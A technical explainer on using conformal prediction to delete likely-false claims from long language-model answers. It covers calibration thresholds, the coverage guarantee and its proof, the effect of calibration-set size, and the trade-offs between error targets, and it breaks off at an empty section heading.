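# Conformal prediction for removing unreliable claims from long language-model answers

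## What claim filtering does and what it promises

Claim filtering makes a language model's long answers more reliable by deleting claims that are likely to be false. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a page of fluent text in which most statements are true and a few, called hallucinations, are false. A claim filter splits the answer into small statements, scores each one for how likely it is to be true, and deletes those that score below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses already checked examples to attach a stated probability to a new prediction. The user picks a probability in advance, such as 90%, and the cut-off is chosen so that a new filtered answer has that probability of containing no false claims. Later work builds on the version in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and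 Hashimoto, 2024).

### One biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks a language model for a short biography of Abraham Lincoln. The model replies that Lincoln was born in Idaho, was the 16th president of the United States, and is best known for leading the country through the Civil War. Lincoln was actually born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The example adapts one from Mohri and Hashimoto.

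The first step after generation is to split the text into claims. A claim is a small statement that a person can check as true or false by itself; some papers call it an "atomic fact" or "sub-claim". Mohri and Hashimoto instructed GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to split the text into small, independent claims without adding information. The Lincoln biography splits into three claims.

Next, a scorer gives each claim a number called the claim score, with higher scores for claims more likely to be true. One of their scorers asks GPT-4 to rate its confidence in the claim from 0 to 1. Another has the model answer the same question five more times and counts how often the new answers support the claim, because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. The filter then keeps the claims that score above a threshold and deletes the rest. The example below applies a threshold of 0.6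 to hypothetical scores for the claims in the biography.

| Claim | True? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was born in Idaho | No | 0.35 | Deleted |
| Lincoln was the 16th US president | Yes | 0.95 | Kept |
| Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War | Yes | 0.85 | Kept |

Finally, a language model merges the two remaining claims into a shorter biography that omits Lincoln's birthplace: Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States, best known for leading the country through the Civil War.

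In one real example, filtering removed the date and place of birth and three supposed nominations for the Governor General's Award from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. It kept his work for The Globe and Mail, his books and his teaching. In another, it removed every claim from a biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera. A sentence expressing uncertainty and recommending a search engine replaced the biography, because the merging prompt tells the model to admit that it doesn't know enough when no claims survive.

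Merging the surviving claims can reintroduce fabricated ones, because the model that writes the final prose can invent claims too, as Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging neither adds nor removes a claim, and suggest showing the list of surviving claims beside the prose so that users can compare the two.

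### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on a calibration set, a collection of questions and answers whose claims have already been labeled true or false. For each answer, the procedure finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. For the Lincoln biography, this is 0.35, which removes the Idaho claim. Another answer might contain a false claim that scored 0.8 and need a threshold of 0.8. An answer with no false claims needs no deletions. The procedure then picks a single threshold for future use, high enough to remove every false claim from about 90% of the calibration answers, with a small correction for the size of the set.

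The user sets the 90% target by choosing an error level α, the accepted probability that a filtered answer still contains a false claim. The target is 1 − α, so an α of 0.1 gives 90%. The target and the threshold are on different scales. A 90% target might lead to a threshold of 0.6 with one scorer and 0.97 with another, and if a scorer's scores are inflated for every claim, the threshold is just higher.

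To apply a threshold set on old answers to new ones, the method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Roughly, if someone shuffled the new case in among the calibration cases, its position would not help identify it. A threshold calibrated on biographies of politicians therefore comes with no guarantee for questions about drug doses. Mohri and Hashimoto say that their guarantee may be lost if the mix of questions changes drastically.

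Two measurements describe how a filter performs. Coverage is the probability that a filtered answer contains no claim labelled false or, in an experiment, the measured share of filtered answers that contain none. Retention is the share of the original claims that survive, which was two out of three in the Lincoln example. A threshold of 0.9 would have reduced retention to one in three and deleted a true claim.

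At 0.96, the filter would remove every claim, and the answer would still count as covered because an empty answer contains no false claim. A filter that deleted everything would therefore reach 100% coverage. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to using coverage alone in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* and also report the non-empty rate, which is the share of filtered answers that keep at least one claim.

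### What 90% coverage means

A coverage of 90% means that out of 100 filtered answers, about 90 contain no false claim and about 10 contain at least one. It does not measure how many errors those 10 answers contain or how serious they are. Later studies use the same all-or-nothing standard. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets targets of 90% and 95% for answers pieced together from several retrieved documents, and an answer meets the standard only if the documents support every claim it keeps.

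Coverage is the share of answers that contain no false claims, which can differ greatly from the share of claims that are true. If 100 filtered answers have ten claims each, and ten of those answers contain one false claim apiece, coverage is 90%, but 990 of the 1,000 claims, or 99%, are true. If every answer contained one false claim, 90% of the claims would still be true, but coverage would be zero.

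A 90% target applies to the whole answer, not to each surviving claim. If an answer kept ten claims and each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each claim would need to be about 99% reliable to bring the whole answer up to 90%. Real claims are rarely independent, but the calculation gives a fair idea of how demanding the target is for a long answer. Before filtering, only about 25 to 30% of the GPT-4 biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto checked were free of false claims.

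The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and possible calibration sets. Someone who asks only about obscure athletes may find errors in many more than one in ten answers, while someone who asks about presidents finds fewer. The 90% is therefore not the probability that a particular athlete's biography is free of false claims.

### From a set of labels to one shorter answer

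Conformal prediction is older than its use on long answers, and in its ordinary form it returns a set of possible answers rather than deleting anything. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it with an image classifier, a program that estimates the probability of each possible label for a photograph. Those estimates may be badly off. To correct for that, one sets aside perhaps 500 labelled photographs that the classifier has never seen and looks up the probability it gave to the correct label for each.

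Suppose a classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.2 in about 90% of a set of labeled photographs. For a new photograph, the method then returns every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A clear picture of a fox squirrel might get only the label "fox squirrel", while a blurred one might also get the labels of two other animals. Averaged over photographs, the returned set contains the correct label about 90% of the time. A larger set indicates a harder picture.

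The guarantee holds no matter how poor the classifier is. If its scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time but useless. Likewise, a claim filter with a bad scorer can still meet its coverage target, but it does so by deleting many true claims.

Sets work well when the options are few and short. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, a 2020 paper, gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where a doctor can act on a set of conditions that includes the true one with 90% probability. Long answers are harder because no program can list every possible text. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues therefore had a model keep writing answers to the same question, discarding near-duplicates and poor candidates, until the collection was likely to contain at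 least one acceptable answer. They used calibration data to determine when to stop. In their illustration, the model drafts reports on a chest X-ray. The first draft wrongly reports an edema (a build-up of fluid), the second wrongly reports congestion, and the third is acceptable.

The guarantee holds, but the radiologist has three reports and no indication of which to believe. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that large sets can be unwieldy. Their second procedure, which is close to claim filtering, partly addresses the problem by selecting single sentences from the drafts so that, with high probability, all the selected sentences are correct.

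Mohri and Hashimoto found a way to keep the logic of sets while showing the reader only one text. They treat an answer as standing for all the more specific statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" along with every other Kentucky birthplace. The answer is correct exactly when the truth lies in its set. Raising the threshold deletes claims, which makes the answer vaguer and enlarges its set, just as adding labels does in the squirrel example. An empty answer rules nothing out, so it always counts as covered.

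### FActScore and claim-by-claim checking

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) strongly influenced the practice of judging long answers one claim at a time. Its researchers drew on earlier work that split summaries into small units of content and on research into automatic fact-checking. They argued that a single verdict on a whole text, or even on a sentence, is too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

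They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators, starting from a draft by a language model, divided each biography into atomic facts, and a second group checked the facts against English Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported atomic facts in } y}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y}$$

The average score over the answers each system gave was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. These systems date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The pattern of errors is of more lasting interest for filtering. All three systems were less accurate about obscure people than famous ones, and less accurate towards the end of a biography than at the start.

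FActScore measures the share of claims that are true, which people confuse with coverage. Its labelling rules still matter to filtering because the calibration labels come from similar checks. *OpenFActScore*, a 2025 open-source version, restates the assumptions behind these rules: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts weigh the same, and the source does not contradict itself. Claims labelled "false" under such rules are often ones that the checker could not find in the source. For example, annotators marked a claim that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities as unsupported because his Wikipedia page did not mention it. Mohri and Hashimoto, who checked claims with Google, also grouped unverifiable claims with false ones, though they let subjective statements pass. Because all claims weigh the same, a wrong birth year counts against an answer as much as an invented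 crime does.

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, and each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Min and colleagues therefore also built an automatic checker, whose best versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each system. They caution that it is less reliable on individual facts, where mistakes in opposite directions no longer cancel out. This matters more for claim filtering than for ranking systems, because calibration needs labels for individual claims.

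The name now refers to a dataset as well as a method. Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 people from the dataset, had GPT-4 write new biographies, and labelled the claims themselves. Chen and colleagues used 601 people, each with a Wikipedia page as reference. Metropolitansky and Larson note in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) that splitting answers into simple claims has become a common fact-checking strategy, and that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the check. A filter that starts from a bad split has the same problem.

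### What deletion cannot do

Filtering removes hallucinations but cannot otherwise improve an answer, as Chen and colleagues point out. It can delete the false claim about Idaho from Lincoln's biography without being able to add the correct state, Kentucky. Facts that the model left out stay missing, and even a perfect coverage figure does not reflect these omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that contains no false claim to delete. It says that she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but it never explains how she regained her place and became queen.

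In mathematics the gap is more obvious, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Mohri and Hashimoto show a problem that asks for the sum of i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly simplified the first and third terms to i, but it also simplified i⁻²⁵ to i instead of −i, so its total was 3i. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total, leaving a correct partial solution, i + i⁻²⁵ + i, for the user to finish. A student might be glad of this, but someone who only wanted the number would still not have it.

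Because of such cases, Emmenegger and colleagues intervene earlier. Once a filter has cut too much, rewriting the rest cannot recover the lost content, so they calibrate which complete answers the model may return, with the option of declining to answer.

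## The calibration procedure and the proof of its guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto's algorithm reduces each checked answer to one number, sorts the numbers, and uses one of them as the threshold. The proof is short and rests on a fact about ranks: if ten people of different heights line up in random order, the last in line has a one-in-ten chance of being the tallest. Most of the effort goes into choosing the number so that this fact yields a guarantee about false claims.

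### Correctness as entailment

Mohri and Hashimoto define correctness relative to a reference, written y\*. The reference might be the right answer to a question, the Wikipedia pages on its subject, or everything a person can find with Google. An answer y is correct if the reference entails it, meaning that y must be true whenever everything in y\* is true. They write this as y\* ⇒ y.

The reference "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" but not "Lincoln was born in a log cabin", so the second claim counts as false even though it is true.

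Entailment also gives a formal definition of the set of more specific statements that an answer stands for:

$$E(y) = \{\,y' : y' \Rightarrow y\,\}$$

In this notation, an answer is correct when y\* lies in E(y).

The proof holds for any definition of entailment. Domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact-checker can supply the verdicts, as long as they return yes or no and always accept an empty answer. The guarantee is then about those verdicts, whether or not they are accurate.

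### The safe threshold of one answer

Take one calibration answer whose claims already have scores and labels. The filter keeps every claim that scores strictly above a threshold t. The answer's safe threshold, r, is the lowest value at and above which no false claim survives:

$$r = \inf\{\,t : \text{for every } t' \ge t,\ y^* \text{ entails every claim scoring above } t'\,\}$$

When the claims are sorted from highest score to lowest, r is the score of the first false claim, so finding it doesn't require a search over thresholds. A threshold at that score deletes the claim, and any lower threshold keeps it. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) defines r as the largest score of any unsupported claim, or −∞ if the answer has none.

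An answer's safe threshold depends only on its highest-scoring false claim, so the number of lower-scoring false claims does not affect calibration. For example, an answer with nine false claims that all score below 0.3 has a lower safe threshold than an answer whose single false claim scores 0.8.

### Choosing the threshold

With n calibration answers there are n safe thresholds. Sort them from smallest to largest, and compute

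$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean "round up". The threshold for new answers, q, is the k-th smallest safe threshold. If k is larger than n, no such value exists, so q is infinite and the filter deletes every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto describe the same value as the k/n quantile of the safe thresholds.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, with safe thresholds of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. A new answer has seven claims, which score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

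| Error level α | Target | (n+1)(1−α) | k | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 8 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | ∞ | None |

The last row shows why the formula uses n + 1 rather than n. With n, 95% of nine is 8.55, which rounds up to nine, so the threshold would be the highest of the nine safe thresholds, 0.90. But a tenth answer has a one-in-ten chance of needing a higher threshold than any of the other nine, so coverage would be only 90%. Nine answers are too few for a 95% target, so with n + 1 the formula sets a threshold that removes every claim. The smallest usable α is 1/(n+1), so a 90% target takes at least 9 calibration answers, 95% at least 19, and 99% at least 99.

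Small calibration sets also make the threshold change in large steps. In the example, it jumps from 0.70 to 0.90 because no calibration answer has a safe threshold in between. An α of 0.15 gives the same filter as an α of 0.1, since 8.5 also rounds up to nine. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, so k was 25 at a target of 80%, 28 at 90% and 30 at 95%. At 95%, their threshold was therefore the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, and one false claim with a very high score could set the threshold for every new answer.

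### Why ties matter

Published versions of the filter differ on whether to keep a claim that scores exactly at the threshold. Chen and colleagues delete it, while Mohri and Hashimoto keep it, as do Rehman and Yeh. The choice matters because the threshold is itself the score of a false claim.

A perfect scorer gives every true claim a 1 and every false claim a 0, so every answer that contains a false claim has a safe threshold of 0. If most answers contain one, the filter's threshold is also 0. The filter then deletes exactly the false claims if it keeps only those scoring above 0, but if it also keeps claims that score 0, it deletes nothing and the guarantee fails.

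Mohri and Hashimoto add a tiny amount of random noise to the scores so that no two are equal. They need it because their scorer that counts supporting answers gives only a few distinct values. Before adding the noise, they break that scorer's ties with GPT-4's stated confidence.

Under the strict rule, ties never reduce coverage, but they can cause the filter to remove true claims. If the threshold is a count of four, the filter removes every claim with a count of four, true or false. Breaking ties with random noise would keep some of these claims, but a claim might then survive one run and not the next.

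### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

The new answer also has a safe threshold, $r_{\text{new}}$, though nobody can compute it because the answer's claims have no labels. The proof depends on how $r_{\text{new}}$ ranks among the calibration answers' thresholds.

Assume for now that no two safe thresholds are equal. Because the cases are exchangeable, every ordering of the n + 1 safe thresholds is equally likely. The new one is therefore as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n+1). Whenever it is, at most k − 1 calibration values lie below it, so it can't exceed q, the k-th smallest of them. This gives

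$$P(r_{\text{new}} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new answer's safe threshold $r_{\text{new}}$ is at most q, then by definition no false claim in that answer scores above q, so the filtered answer is correct. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α. If k exceeds n, the filter returns an empty answer, which always counts as correct.

In the example, the nine safe thresholds divide the number line into ten gaps. Before anyone draws the cases, the new answer's safe threshold has the same chance of landing in each gap. At α = 0.2, eight of the ten gaps lie below the threshold of 0.70, so the filter has an 80% chance of succeeding. It fails if the new safe threshold lands in one of the top two gaps. For the answer with seven claims, this happens if any of the claims scoring 0.95, 0.85 or 0.75 is false.

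This bound still holds under the strict rule when values tie. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that ties can only increase the probability that a given exchangeable value is no larger than the k-th smallest.

No part of the argument depends on language. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it from a 2008 tutorial on conformal prediction by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, changing only the number that each case contributes.

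### Why coverage is not much higher

Mohri and Hashimoto also prove an upper bound. Rounding up adds less than one, so k is less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1, and

$$\frac{k}{n+1} < 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The gap between the two bounds is 0.1 with nine calibration answers, about 0.04 with 25, and about 0.001 with 1,000.

For this to limit coverage, $r_{\text{new}}$ must also be no larger than q whenever the filtered answer is correct. This requires nesting, which means that raising the threshold never turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. A filter that only deletes claims has this property, because deleting one claim can't make the remaining ones false.

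Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a lower bound for a looser standard of correctness, in which users accept an answer if, say, at least 70% of its remaining claims are true. Nesting can fail under this standard. Suppose four claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the one scoring 0.9 is false. Keeping all four meets the standard, because 75% are true. Raising the threshold to 0.6 deletes the true claim with that score and leaves two true claims out of three, which is below 70%.

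This is why the definition of a safe threshold also requires every higher threshold to be safe. Here the safe threshold is 0.9, where no claims remain. The lower bound still holds, but the answer would also have passed at 0.5, so coverage can exceed the upper bound. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) controls quantities such as the average share of false claims among those kept. Instead of nesting, it assumes that this share changes smoothly with the threshold and that swapping one calibration case for another has little effect on the result.

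Coverage can also exceed the upper bound because of answers that are entirely true. These answers all have a safe threshold of −∞, so they tie, and adding noise to the scores can't break the ties because the answers have no false claim to score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Rehman and Yeh found that about 85% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were fully supported before any filtering. Deleting claims can't lower that share, so coverage at their 80% target had to be at least about 85%, above the formula's upper bound of 83%. This excess is harmless because it comes from answers that needed no filtering.

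Rounding and ties cause the same overshoot in coverage in other uses of conformal prediction. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023), which deals with numerical predictions, corrects for both by choosing at random between neighbouring cut-offs. Without this correction, one method might look more cautious than another only because its coverage had overshot.

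### What a bad scorer costs

The proof holds for any scorer, including one that assigns scores at random. Mohri and Hashimoto used such a scorer as a baseline in their experiments, along with an "oracle" that scores claims by their true labels.

With random scores, the procedure meets its guarantee by removing nearly every claim. Suppose every answer has ten claims, two of them false, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. An answer's safe threshold is the larger of its two false claims' scores. Both fall below a threshold q with probability q². To reach 90% coverage with a large calibration set, q² must be 0.9, so q is about 0.95. Only about 5% of true claims score higher than that. On average, an answer keeps fewer than one of its eight true claims, and about 59% of answers have no claims left.

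The oracle meets the same target and keeps all eight true claims in every answer.

A good scorer needs to give true claims higher scores than false ones, even when the claims come from different answers, because the same threshold applies to every answer. A scorer might rank the claims in an athlete's biography correctly but still score the false ones higher than true claims about Lincoln. A threshold high enough to remove the false claims about the athlete would then also remove those true claims about Lincoln.

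### What the proof assumes

Exchangeability applies to whole cases, each made up of a question, its answer and the labels on its claims. The claims within an answer can depend on one another in any way, because each answer contributes only one number to the calculation. For the same reason, n is the number of answers, so 50 biographies with 20 claims each give n = 50, not 1,000.

Exchangeable cases can depend on each other. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the example of an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a marble and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each draw affects the next, yet any two orderings of the same colours are equally likely. The steps that produce an answer can also vary from question to question. In Rehman and Yeh's system, a language model chose its own follow-up searches, so some answers drew on more searches than others. The proof still holds as long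 as calibration questions and new questions go through the same procedure. Switching to a different model after calibration would break exchangeability.

The labels also have to be correct, or the guarantee covers agreement with the labeller rather than factual accuracy. Suppose an annotator in the example wrongly labelled the false claim that scored 0.90 as true, and the next-highest false claim in that answer scored 0.50. At α = 0.2, the threshold would drop from 0.70 to 0.60, and the new answer would keep a fourth claim, the one scoring 0.65. Labelling true claims false can raise the threshold, so that fewer claims are kept.

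Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, so they labelled the claims themselves before running any experiments. Chen and colleagues labelled claims with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and compared its labels with human ones. Rehman and Yeh used the same model family to write the answers and to check them. The checker could therefore accept a false claim because it makes the same mistake as the writer, and this wouldn't lower measured coverage, because the same checker graded the test answers.

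The user also has to choose a scorer before looking at the calibration labels. A scorer trained on those labels could memorise the false claims and give them low scores. The safe thresholds would then be too low, and false claims that the scorer had never seen would stay in the answers. Trying ten prompts on the calibration set and keeping the one that deletes the fewest claims is a milder form of the same mistake. Prinster and colleagues describe this bias for AI systems in general: choosing the system with the lowest estimated risk favours systems whose estimated risk happens to be too low. The usual remedy is to build the scorer and choose the threshold on separate data, which is why statisticians call the method split conformal prediction.

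Finally, the proof relies on the assumption that merging neither adds nor removes a claim. If M is the model that does the merging, this means:

$$y^* \Rightarrow M(c_1,\dots,c_m) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y^* \Rightarrow c_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

This lets annotators label each claim once instead of checking a new text for every possible threshold, and it also ensures nesting. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, it depended on GPT-4 following instructions. In the prompt for biographies, they told GPT-4 that the facts were true and that it should use only those facts. In the prompt for search questions, they forbade additional information twice.

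The paper also gives a slower algorithm that doesn't need the assumption. An annotator checks the text that M writes from the highest-scoring claim alone, then the text it writes from the top two claims, and continues until a text contains something false. The score of the claim added last becomes the safe threshold. Checking these texts catches errors that M introduces as well as those already in the claims, so the lower bound holds for the finished prose. But an answer with 20 claims could require checking 20 whole texts.

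### How much depends on the calibration set

The guarantee averages over the choice of calibration set, but a user typically draws one set and applies its threshold to thousands of answers. That threshold's long-run coverage on new questions may be above or below the target. In the worked example, which used nine calibration answers and a target of 80%, about one in five calibration sets would produce a threshold with long-run coverage below 70%.

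If the cases are independent draws from the same source and no safe thresholds tie, the distribution of long-run coverage has an exact form. Replace each safe threshold with its percentile, the share of all possible answers whose safe thresholds are no higher. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The long-run coverage of a threshold is its percentile, so the coverage of q is the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a value follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

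$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k)$$

Its mean is k/(n+1), the same figure that appears in the proof, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that it also holds for exchangeable cases that aren't independent. The distribution depends only on n and α, so it is the same for biographies and mathematics, however good the scorer is. The exception is again a model whose answers are often entirely true, because coverage can't fall below the share of answers that were correct before any claims were removed.

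Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time. At α = 0.2, k is 21 and the standard deviation of long-run coverage is about 7.6 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets this size give a long-run coverage below the 80% target, and about 9% give one below 70%. They observed a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which also includes the chance variation from testing on only 25 answers.

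The spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labelled answers. At α = 0.2:

| Calibration answers | k | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 80.8% | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 81 | 80.2% | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 321 | 80.0% | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 801 | 80.0% | 1.3 points |

Average coverage hardly changes with the size of the calibration set, so a theorem about averages can make a small set look better than it is. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works through the case of 30 calibration examples and a 90% target. About 15% of such sets give coverage below 85%, and about 4% give coverage below 80%.

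Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% at a 90% target. Marques calculates that a user needs at least 128 labelled answers to be 95% sure that coverage is within five percentage points of a 90% target, and at least 3,448 to be equally sure that it is within one point. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid for human checking, the smaller set would cost about $500 and the larger about $14,000.

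A user who can't collect more labels can choose a higher threshold instead. With 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the standard rule picks the 21st smallest safe threshold, which gives a long-run coverage of at least 80% for 58% of calibration sets. Picking the 23rd smallest raises that share to about 90%, but the filter then deletes more claims.

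## What different error targets cost in deleted claims

The strict standard used so far allows no false claim anywhere in an answer, so it gets harder to meet as answers get longer. A biography of 20 claims, each independently 98% likely to be true, contains 0.4 false claims on average, but the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If this one biography had to be free of false claims with 90% probability, 15 of its claims would have to be deleted.

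When every claim is true with the same probability p, the largest number that can stay is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-p}$$

where the brackets mean "round down".

| Chance that each claim is true | Chance that 20 claims are all true | Claims that can stay at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 2 |
| 98% | 67% | 5 |
| 99% | 82% | 10 |
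| 99.5% | 90% | 21 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 105 |

Halving the error rate per claim roughly doubles how long an answer can be. A good scorer also allows longer answers. If one or two unreliable claims account for most of the risk and the scorer finds them, the rest may be reliable enough to keep. Errors also tend to cluster. For example, a model that confuses two people gets several facts wrong at once. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more answers with no errors.

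The marginal guarantee is looser than this calculation because it averages over all answers. Suppose a quarter of a system's answers are 20-claim biographies with a 67% chance of being error-free, and the rest are short replies with a 98% chance. About 90% of all answers are then error-free, so a filter with a 90% target could delete nothing, and about a third of the biographies would still contain an error.

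### How many answers a filter has to change

A share μ of raw answers contain an error, and at most a share α of all answers may contain one after filtering. Any filter must therefore change at least a share μ − α of all answers, because a faulty answer it leaves unchanged is still faulty.

Roughly 75% of the biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto checked contained a false claim. With μ = 0.75 and an error target of α = 0.20, at least 55% of answers must lose claims, whatever scorer is used. A perfect scorer could reach this minimum by deleting only the false claims from those answers. At this target, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed about half the claims from most biographies.

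The floor is higher for a system that must either give its whole answer or withhold it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works it out as follows. Let p be the share of answers that the system gives. At most a share α of those may be faulty, and at best every withheld answer is faulty, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

$$1-p \ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

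With the same numbers, the system has to withhold at least 69% of its answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them faulty, it withholds 69 faulty ones and gives the other 31, of which six (19%) are faulty.

The 55% and 69% figures differ because they have different denominators. Kotte counts errors only among the answers given, while coverage counts an empty answer as correct. If a claim filter emptied 55 of the 75 faulty answers and changed nothing else, its coverage would be 80%, but 20 of the 45 non-empty answers (44%) would contain an error.

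Kotte's experiments used structured outputs, such as lists of names extracted from text, database records, short answers and multiple-choice labels, rather than long prose. These outputs can be partly wrong, so μ is the average error rather than the share of faulty answers. For extracting names from news text with a 10% target, the floor was 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model and 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. For a set of short search questions, the floor averaged 78.2% across five models. A system reaches the floor only if its scores rank the answers well enough. If the scores carry no information, it has to withhold everything whenever μ is above α.

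### Looser targets on one example

If the strict target deletes too many claims, a user can instead allow a fixed number of false claims, require only a certain share of the claims to be true, or limit the average share of false claims. The example below compares these options on one answer with ten claims, sorted by score. The last two columns show how many false claims remain if the filter keeps every claim down to that row.

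| Score | True? | False claims kept | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | No | 1 | 33% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 1 | 25% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 1 | 20% |
| 0.50 | Yes | 1 | 17% |
| 0.40 | No | 2 | 29% |
| 0.30 | Yes | 2 | 25% |
| 0.20 | No | 3 | 33% |
| 0.10 | Yes | 3 | 30% |

F(t) is the number of false claims that score above a threshold t, and N(t) is the number of all claims that do. The strict target requires F(t) to be zero, so the safe threshold is 0.80 and two claims stay.

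To allow at most k false claims, the procedure requires

$$P\big(F(q) \le k\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The safe threshold of an answer is now the score of its (k+1)-th highest-scoring false claim. With k = 1, the threshold is 0.40 and six claims remain, one of them false. The rest of the calibration procedure and its proof are unchanged, because deleting a claim cannot increase the number of false ones.

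To require that at least a share a of the surviving claims be true, the condition is

$$P\left(\frac{F(q)}{N(q)} \le 1-a\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

and an empty answer passes. With a = 0.8, six of the claims in the example would pass, since five of them are true. But a safe threshold also has to be safe at every higher value, and keeping three claims fails because one in three is false. The safe threshold therefore stays at 0.80, and the looser standard gains nothing.

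Tolerating some false claims doesn't help when the first false claim ranks too high. If it ranks j-th by score, it makes up 1/j of the claims kept at that point, so the tolerance can help only if 1/j is at most 1 − a, where a is the required fraction of true claims. The first false claim has to rank fourth or lower at a = 0.7, fifth or lower at 0.8, and tenth or lower at 0.9, so an answer with fewer than ten claims gets no benefit from a 90% standard.

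The third option limits the average share of false claims:

$$E\left[\frac{F(q)}{N(q)}\right] \le \alpha$$

The share counts as zero when nothing survives. Because this is an average over answers, clean answers can make up for faulty ones, so the example needs more than one answer. Suppose the calibration set has 100 answers, of which 50 look like the one in the table and 50 contain ten true claims with the same scores. At α = 0.2, the targets lead to these filters:

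| Target | Threshold | Claims kept per answer | False claims left in each faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim in 80% of answers | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| At most one false claim in 80% of answers | 0.40 | 6 | 1 |
| At least 80% of claims true in 80% of answers | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| Average share false at most 20% | None | 10 | 3 |

The last filter deletes nothing, because an average of 15% false claims is already below the limit. Half the answers are still 30% false.

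At the same α, a limit on the average share of false claims is much weaker than the strict target. A filter that meets the strict target also keeps the average at or below α, because the share is zero in answers that pass and at most 100% in those that fail. The reverse isn't true. An average of 10% could mean that every answer is one-tenth false, or that one answer in ten is completely false and the rest have no false claims. With that average, though, at most a third of answers can be 30% false or worse.

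### Losses that fall as claims disappear

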